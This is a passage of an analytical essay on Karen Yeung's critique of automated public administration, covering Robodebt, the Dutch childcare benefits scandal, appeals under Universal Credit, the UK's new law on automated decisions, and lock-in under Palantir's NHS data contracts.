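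The scheme's developers understood the implications of averaging when they included it. The Department of Social Services had advised that using it to determine benefits was unlawful, but the proposal that the cabinet considered in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

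The Commission found that another official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 after public criticism. The Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful, and the department resumed the paused scheme. It continued until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging broke social security law. The Commission cleared four other people and did not refer the two officials for prosecution because it lacked enough evidence admissible in a criminal court.

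These findings strongly support Yeung's claim that digital defaults can be political choices. They give less support to her idea that complicated software hides such choices. Anyone could have understood the calculation, but the ministers who approved the scheme did not see it in the proposal.

Redress has already taken longer than the scheme ran. The government cancelled the debts based on averaging and promised to refund what it had collected. An initial class action settlement paid about A$112 million in 2022. After the inquiry uncovered new information, the claimants' lawyers appealed, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered for a share, which works out to an average of A$3,800 each.

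Victims again had to act to get their money, since anyone who missed the May 2026 registration deadline gets nothing from the new settlement. Those who accept a fixed sum should receive it by March 2027, while those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. Tax and recovery rules could also have reduced the compensation, as the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* explains, so the government had to promise exemptions.

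### Harsh software or harsh rules?

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a partly self-learning system that the tax authorities began using in 2013 to score applicants for fraud risk. Yeung writes that the system operated without meaningful human oversight, and that the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents, with ethnic minorities suffering disproportionately. More than a thousand children from affected families went into care, though that figure doesn't show how many would have entered care anyway.

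Yeung says the system was configured so harshly that a small mistake or late payment could lead to an accusation of fraud and a demand that the family repay all the benefit it had received. Her description fits the administration better than the software. The model helped select families for checking, but the demand for full repayment came from how officials, and for years the courts, read the law. A family picked at random could have faced the same demand. Kempeneer, who blames older management reforms for much of what people attribute to analytics, could fairly cite this case as support, but the model still helped determine which families faced the rule.

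In Arkansas, the software caused more of the harm directly, because it assessed how much care disabled people needed. It recorded a person with an amputated foot as having "no foot problems", which counted as a reason to give less help. Yeung reports that severely disabled people were left alone for hours without food, medicine or access to a toilet. A home visitor would have seen the missing foot, but the state let the software's categories determine the result, and recipients had to persuade an official that it was wrong.

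Yeung also says that the system harmed half of the state's Medicaid recipients. She can only mean half of the people in the care programme, because Medicaid is the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, and most of them don't need a carer at home.

### Appeals and the individual case

Yeung also regards the right to challenge a decision as a matter of design. Britain's Universal Credit was "digital by default", so claimants normally applied and dealt with the department through an online account. But they could submit appeals only manually and had to live on reduced payments while they waited, she writes, relying on a 2020 report by Richard Pope, a founding member of the Government Digital Service. She suggests that a state may use such obstacles deliberately to keep appeals down.

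Claimants who have asked the department to reconsider a decision can now appeal online to an independent tribunal through the government's website. Appeals may have moved online later because agile teams build a service in stages and might well start with claims, but that order was still a choice about whose needs came first. An online form also doesn't restore a reduced payment during the wait or show claimants how the department calculated it.

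According to Pope, Universal Credit's designers also intended from the outset to let policymakers reward or punish detailed combinations of circumstances and behaviour. This kind of "personalised" service let the state tailor its demands to each claimant but gave claimants little power to adapt the service to their own lives. For Yeung, this deepens responsibilisation, because the right to support comes to depend on behaving as the government wants. She adds that treating everyone alike has its own value as an expression of solidarity and political equality.

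Yeung wants officials to follow the principle of individualised justice when they decide on people's rights, judging each case on its merits without generalising from earlier ones. A machine learning model can't do this alone, because it works by generalising from earlier cases.

Ranchordás (2024), in *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State*, shares much of this worry. She argues that governments increasingly see citizens as data points, and that citizens see less of government as its service counters close. But she rejects more exceptions and more discretion for officials as the remedy. She thinks tailor-made decisions should remain exceptional because they conflict with consistency, efficiency and the rule of law. All law sorts people into categories and ignores some of what makes them unique.

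Her objection to a general right to special treatment is a good one, but the Robodebt victims didn't need an exception. Social security law already required the department to look at what people earned in the relevant fortnight. A clerk who applied that rule mechanically, without empathy, would have found that the casual worker owed nothing. The Dutch parents did need someone to soften a rule, or parliament to change it.

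Individual appeals are also a slow way to correct a mistake that software repeats for everyone. In *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era*, Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020) argue that public law should be able to address system-wide faults as well as individual cases. They point out that this is harder in Australia than in Europe because Australia has no federal human rights charter. The Dutch campaigners who defeated the fraud-detection system SyRI could rely on the European Convention on Human Rights.

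In *Challenging New Public Analytics with a Public Understanding of Technology*, Siddharth Peter de Souza argues that the public should have a say earlier. He draws on the economist Amartya Sen's idea of agency, people's capacity to achieve their own goals and values. He says people need room to deliberate, so that the state doesn't make decisions about them without their involvement. He expects them to disagree with one another as well as with the government, so finding one representative "user" would not be enough.

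Yeung cites a study by Heather Broomfield and Lisa Reutter, which found that the "user needs" behind Norwegian digital services tended to come from "a kind of brainstorming" among developers, with little direct contact with citizens. Consultation might well have exposed the flaw in Robodebt, because casual workers could have explained that their pay wasn't steady. But it might not have stopped the scheme, since officials went ahead after their own colleagues had told them it was unlawful.

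### How often does this happen?

Yeung chose systems that had already become scandals. They show how automation can do harm, but not how often it does, because she doesn't compare them with automated systems that work tolerably well. One of her sources for Robodebt, a study of systems that governments had cancelled, has the same limitation.

The cases also can't show whether human officials would do better. Officials lose letters, misread forms and treat similar people differently, and such mistakes rarely reach the newspapers because each affects one household. Researchers could take random samples of automated and human decisions on similar claims and have independent reviewers check them for errors for or against the claimant. Counting successful appeals wouldn't be enough, because people who don't notice a mistake don't appeal. Yeung offers no such comparison, so her evidence doesn't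 show that automation makes public administration less accurate overall.

Her argument about scale has better support. An official who wrongly averaged one person's income would create one false debt, whereas by late 2016 the Australian department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. Central control should also make mistakes easier to correct, since changing one rule protects everyone from then on, but only once somebody in charge accepts that the rule is wrong, which took about four years in Australia.

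### What British law now requires

Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has given organisations in Britain more freedom to make significant decisions about people entirely by machine. Data protection law previously barred such decisions in general, unless the person gave explicit consent, a contract made the decision necessary or legislation authorised it. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, so an automated assessment for a disability benefit would still face them.

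In return, the organisation must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. These duties apply only if no human had a "meaningful" part in the decision. A claimant whose payments stopped automatically could therefore insist on human intervention, but one whom the software flagged and an investigator then pursued might not have these rights, because the agency could say that the investigator made the decision.

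The Act gives people a way to respond to automated decisions, which is part of what Yeung wants. But it doesn't generally require an agency to keep paying while it resolves a doubt, or to prove that its data is correct before it acts. Robodebt shows why these requirements matter, because the Australian department also wrote to people and invited them to send evidence. Human intervention would have helped the casual worker only if the official had the authority to reject averaging. If the official could only ask for her payslips, she would still have owed A$2,600 until she found them.

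## How outsourcing moves public power to private suppliers

British public bodies have relied heavily on private firms to build and run their analytics. Contracting out was already routine after three decades of New Public Management. In 2014–15, the government spent £242 billion on external suppliers, or 31% of public expenditure. Yeung thinks agencies now rely on firms even more because they struggle to recruit and keep data scientists, and because they can rent software for a monthly fee without a large initial investment.

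Economists call the agency in such a deal the principal and the firm its agent. The principal hires the agent because it lacks the time, information or expertise to do the work, and for the same reason it can't fully check what the agent does. This becomes a problem when the two want different things. Suppose the welfare agency in the fraud example pays a firm a share of the money investigators recover. The firm will prefer the lower threshold, because it earns more when investigators find more fraud and loses nothing when they pursue honest people. The agency could set a limit on false accusations in the contract, but it would need staff who understood the model well enough to enforce that limit.

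### What a contract can protect

Public lawyers have long worried that firms working for profit will neglect openness, fairness and due process. But the Harvard legal scholar Jody Freeman argues in *Extending Public Accountability Through Privatization* (2006) that governments can use outsourcing contracts to make firms commit to public goals in exchange for lucrative work. She calls this "publicization". For example, a contract could oblige the fraud-scoring firm to explain its scores to claimants. In *The Contracting State* (2001), she had predicted that pressure to include public-law norms in contracts would intensify.

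In Yeung's summary, Freeman gives three signs that outsourcing is especially risky. The first is that the quality of the service is hard to specify because the service is complex and politically contentious. The second is that its users are poor, politically weak or unable to go elsewhere. The third is that the government is outsourcing for ideological rather than practical reasons, which can indicate corruption or capture, where an industry controls the officials who should be controlling it. Fraud scoring for benefit claimants shows the first two signs, whatever the government's motives.

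*The Proper Scope of Government*, by Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, presents an economic model in which a private contractor has stronger incentives than a government employee both to improve a service and to cut its costs. But the contractor typically cuts costs too much, because it ignores the damage to aspects of quality that the contract can't specify. Yeung cites Jane Andrew's study of privately run Australian prisons, which found something similar. The operators proved their compliance with whatever was easy to count, monitoring was often a box-ticking exercise, and governments sometimes did nothing about breaches.

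Yeung herself objects that Freeman expects the government to look after the public. She regards the public as the real principal and the executive (ministers and their officials) as its agent, which then hires the firm. A contract therefore protects the public only if the executive wants it to. Voters can remove a government at the next election, but few will base their vote on the terms of a software contract, and they can't object to terms they haven't seen. Parliament could oversee outsourcing on their behalf, but Yeung considers its oversight minimal.

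### The Covid-19 datastore

Her main case began in late March 2020, when the National Health Service (NHS) in England announced a datastore for the pandemic. The firms involved included Palantir, an American data analytics company with a large military business. Foxglove, a public-interest law firm, and the website openDemocracy asked to see the contracts and threatened to go to court. The government refused, saying that the firms' commercial interests outweighed the public interest in transparency. It released heavily redacted versions a few hours before proceedings were due to start.

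The contracts originally gave the firms rights to train machine learning models on NHS data for profit. Government lawyers replied that an amendment to one firm's contract had fixed the problem, but they had not disclosed the amendment.

Yeung also points to what Palantir charged. She gives no source for the first two prices in the table, but she cites a Foxglove press release that has the £23 million figure in its title. The last row shows the contract that followed.

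| Palantir's NHS work | Length | Price | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datastore, from March 2020 | 4 months | £1 | 25p |
| Datastore, from June 2020 | 4 months | £1 million | £250,000 |
| Datastore, from December 2020 | 2 years | £23 million | £960,000 |
| Federated Data Platform, awarded November 2023 | Up to 7 years | Up to £330 million | Up to £3.9 million |

Yeung thinks the NHS became dependent on private suppliers. An agency without in-house skill can't judge a supplier's work, and secrecy prevents outsiders from judging it. The agency's staff also build their routines around the supplier's software, technical standards and protocols. This makes leaving the supplier expensive, which is known as lock-in, so the supplier can raise its price.

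Suppose an agency pays a supplier £20 million a year, and a rival would do the same work for the same price. Switching would cost the agency £30 million, because it would have to move the data, retrain staff and run two systems side by side for a while. On a three-year renewal, the existing supplier could charge almost £10 million a year more than the rival and still be the cheaper option. A firm that expects to gain this advantage has good reason to bid very low for the first contract, even as low as £1.

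The prices could also have risen because the firm was doing more work. Yeung doesn't compare what the three datastore contracts covered, and the later platform serves far more organisations. The prices fit her explanation, but to test it she would need to know what a rival would have charged for the same work at each renewal.

Yeung's point about risk holds whatever the price. If a supplier fails, hospitals still have to treat patients, so the taxpayer has to pay for a replacement. She calls this the "privatisation of profit and the socialisation of risk", a phrase she borrows from Graeme Scott, a consultant on public sector contracting.

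### The Federated Data Platform

When Yeung gave her lecture, the NHS was planning a permanent system, the Federated Data Platform, to connect patient and hospital data across England. She expected Palantir to win the contract, which was reportedly worth £240 million, or £360 million with extensions. A consortium led by Palantir won it in November 2023, for up to £330 million over seven years.

She also said the government appeared to have broken a promise it made in 2021, when it settled a second Foxglove case by agreeing not to give Palantir a long-term role without consulting the public. A minister later told Parliament that the NHS did not plan to consult on the nature or remit of the platform.

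NHS England defends the contract in its *Contract explainer*. Any eligible supplier could bid, and several assessors scored the bids against set criteria. The NHS committed to only three years, with options to extend. It can export its data at any time, its own staff maintain many of the national products, and hospitals keep their main patient records in other systems. The NHS owns whatever it commissions, including the data model, although Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the underlying software.

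The contract also bars Palantir from using NHS data to develop its own products, for instance by training an AI model. The datastore contracts originally allowed this, so the change supports Freeman's view that contracts can carry public values. But it came after campaigners forced the disclosure of the earlier terms, as one would expect from Yeung's account.

It is less clear how far these terms prevent lock-in. Exporting the data deals with only part of the £30 million in the example above, because an application that the NHS owns may not run on another supplier's platform. DAUK (2026), a doctors' association, asked the government in September to show how portable the system was and to publish a transition plan. UK Parliament's *Palantir and the NHS (No. 2)* (2026), a motion signed by 33 MPs, objects that the subscription model leaves the NHS "without real ownership".

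By June 2026, 139 hospital trusts were live on the platform (NHS England, *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits*, 2026). The government maintains that it has not formally mandated the platform (Parallel Parliament, *NHS England*, 2026). But a minister said that, under its planning framework, the government expects every provider to join and start using the core products by 2028/29 (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2026).

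The benefits are disputed. According to NHS data reported by Koopman (2026) in *NHS data counters claims that £330m Palantir deal has led to 'no improvement'*, a hospital tool cut delays by up to 28%. Foxglove says that a third of the trusts using the platform's tools were carrying out fewer operations than before. Neither figure settles the dispute, because the first is a best case and operations may fall for reasons unrelated to software. An independent evaluation led by Imperial College London should help, but its final report isn't due until 2029.

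Oversight has also been a problem. Patient Safety Learning's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* reports that a health minister apologised to MPs in June 2026 because NHS England had given the National Data Guardian, the official adviser on patient confidentiality, an incorrect description of who could see identifiable patient information. A watchdog in this position relies on the executive for its facts, much as the public does in Yeung's account.

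### The decision to leave in 2029

The first three-year term ends in March 2027. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) urged the government to use a break clause to leave the contract then. The MPs wanted a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*.

On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that ministers had instead decided to extend Palantir's NHS contract by two years. It will now end in March 2029, as Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) reports. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said the NHS must avoid "being locked into any single technology". The next tender will favour open standards and be open to foreign firms, but Stan (2026) notes in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* that Frith did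 not say whether Palantir could bid. Palantir welcomed the decision.

In effect, the government has taken the contract's first extension and turned down the last two. Hegarty (2026) writes in Foxglove's *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* that the result "looks disturbingly like" vendor lock-in.

A government review reportedly found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months. Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, replies that nobody had to replace it that quickly, because the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after termination. This answers the review well but concedes that leaving could take two years. Both sides therefore accept some dependence on Palantir, but they disagree about whether ministers could have started to end it sooner.

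The timetable is already tight. The tender will begin in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. If it starts in July, the NHS will choose a supplier about two months before Palantir's contract ends. If it starts in December, the choice will come about three months after the contract ends. By then every hospital is supposed to be using the platform, so the NHS will have more to move than if it left earlier.

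### Capture or lack of skill?

Yeung offers two explanations for why the executive agreed to such favourable terms. Ministers or officials may have expected some political or economic benefit, through capture or even corruption. Or the state may have lacked the skill to build the systems itself or to supervise those who did. She doesn't choose between them and has no direct evidence of corruption.

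The emergency is a third possible explanation, at least for the first contract, because in March 2020 the NHS needed a working system within weeks. But the emergency doesn't explain why the government fought to keep the terms secret.

Correspondence would be the most direct evidence of capture. In February 2026, 60 MPs signed UK Parliament's *Palantir and the NHS* (2026), a motion calling for the publication of any documents exchanged between the government and Palantir or Lord Mandelson, a former minister. A defence minister had denied that Mandelson influenced a separate Ministry of Defence contract with Palantir, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026), but the denial did not cover the NHS contract. Letters showing that Palantir lobbied hard would prove little, since most large suppliers lobby hard. Records of ministers overruling officials who had recommended a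 cheaper or safer option would be much stronger evidence.

If lack of technical skill is the main cause, departments without it should get poor terms from all their suppliers, including those without political connections, and the terms should improve as departments hire engineers. If capture is the main cause, well-connected firms should get better terms than others, even from skilled buyers. The next NHS tender will partly test this, because NHS England says it now has the in-house skills that Yeung thought the state lacked. Both explanations could be true, since officials who can't judge a product have to rely more on what its seller tells them.

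Like the scandals, a single prominent contract can't show how often outsourcing moves power to suppliers, and campaigners have studied Palantir's far more closely than the average software deal. The MPs' report describes a wider reliance on a few suppliers, and the committee thought it "irresponsible" to go ahead with digital ID until the government had dealt with that reliance, as Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"* reports. A general claim would still need a sample of analytics contracts, with the number of bidders at each renewal, the change in price for the same work, and how often the buyer switched suppliers.

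### What suppliers and governments must now disclose

The old procurement rules already required some openness, but the government did not always comply. In February 2021 the High Court found that the health secretary had acted unlawfully by failing to publish details of Covid contracts within 30 days. The rules were also limited, since publishing the contracts themselves was left to government policy.

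The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, requires more. For most contracts worth over £5 million, the authority must publish the contract within 90 days, set performance indicators and report on them at least once a year. It must also generally give notice before substantially changing a contract or awarding one without competition. A datastore deal that grew from £1 to £23 million would leave a much clearer public record today. The Act will apply to the next NHS tender but not to the existing contract, which the NHS awarded under the old rules.

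Authorities may still withhold sensitive commercial information if they judge that an overriding public interest justifies it. The government made a similar argument about the datastore in 2020. The Act also does not specifically require anyone to publish design choices such as a fraud threshold. An indicator like "99% of scores delivered on time" would not provide any information about the honest people flagged.

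Taylor doubts that better procurement is enough. In her reply to Yeung, she asks when a commercial firm that helps shape large-scale interventions on the public should itself count as a public-sector actor, and how firms escape that definition.

Britain's Human Rights Act partly addresses this by covering private bodies when they perform "functions of a public nature". But in 2007 the House of Lords held that a private care home did not qualify when it looked after residents for a council, and Parliament had to change the law to include such homes. A software supplier deals with citizens less directly than a care home does. NHS England describes Palantir as a data "processor" that acts only on the instructions of NHS users, which on its face makes it a tool of the public body.

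That description is fair as long as the public body actually gives the instructions. If the welfare agency let its supplier set the fraud threshold, the firm would be deciding how many honest people were investigated, however the contract described its role. Public-law duties could apply to whoever sets the threshold, but they would also have to bind the agency. Otherwise, the agency could avoid its own duties by letting the firm decide.
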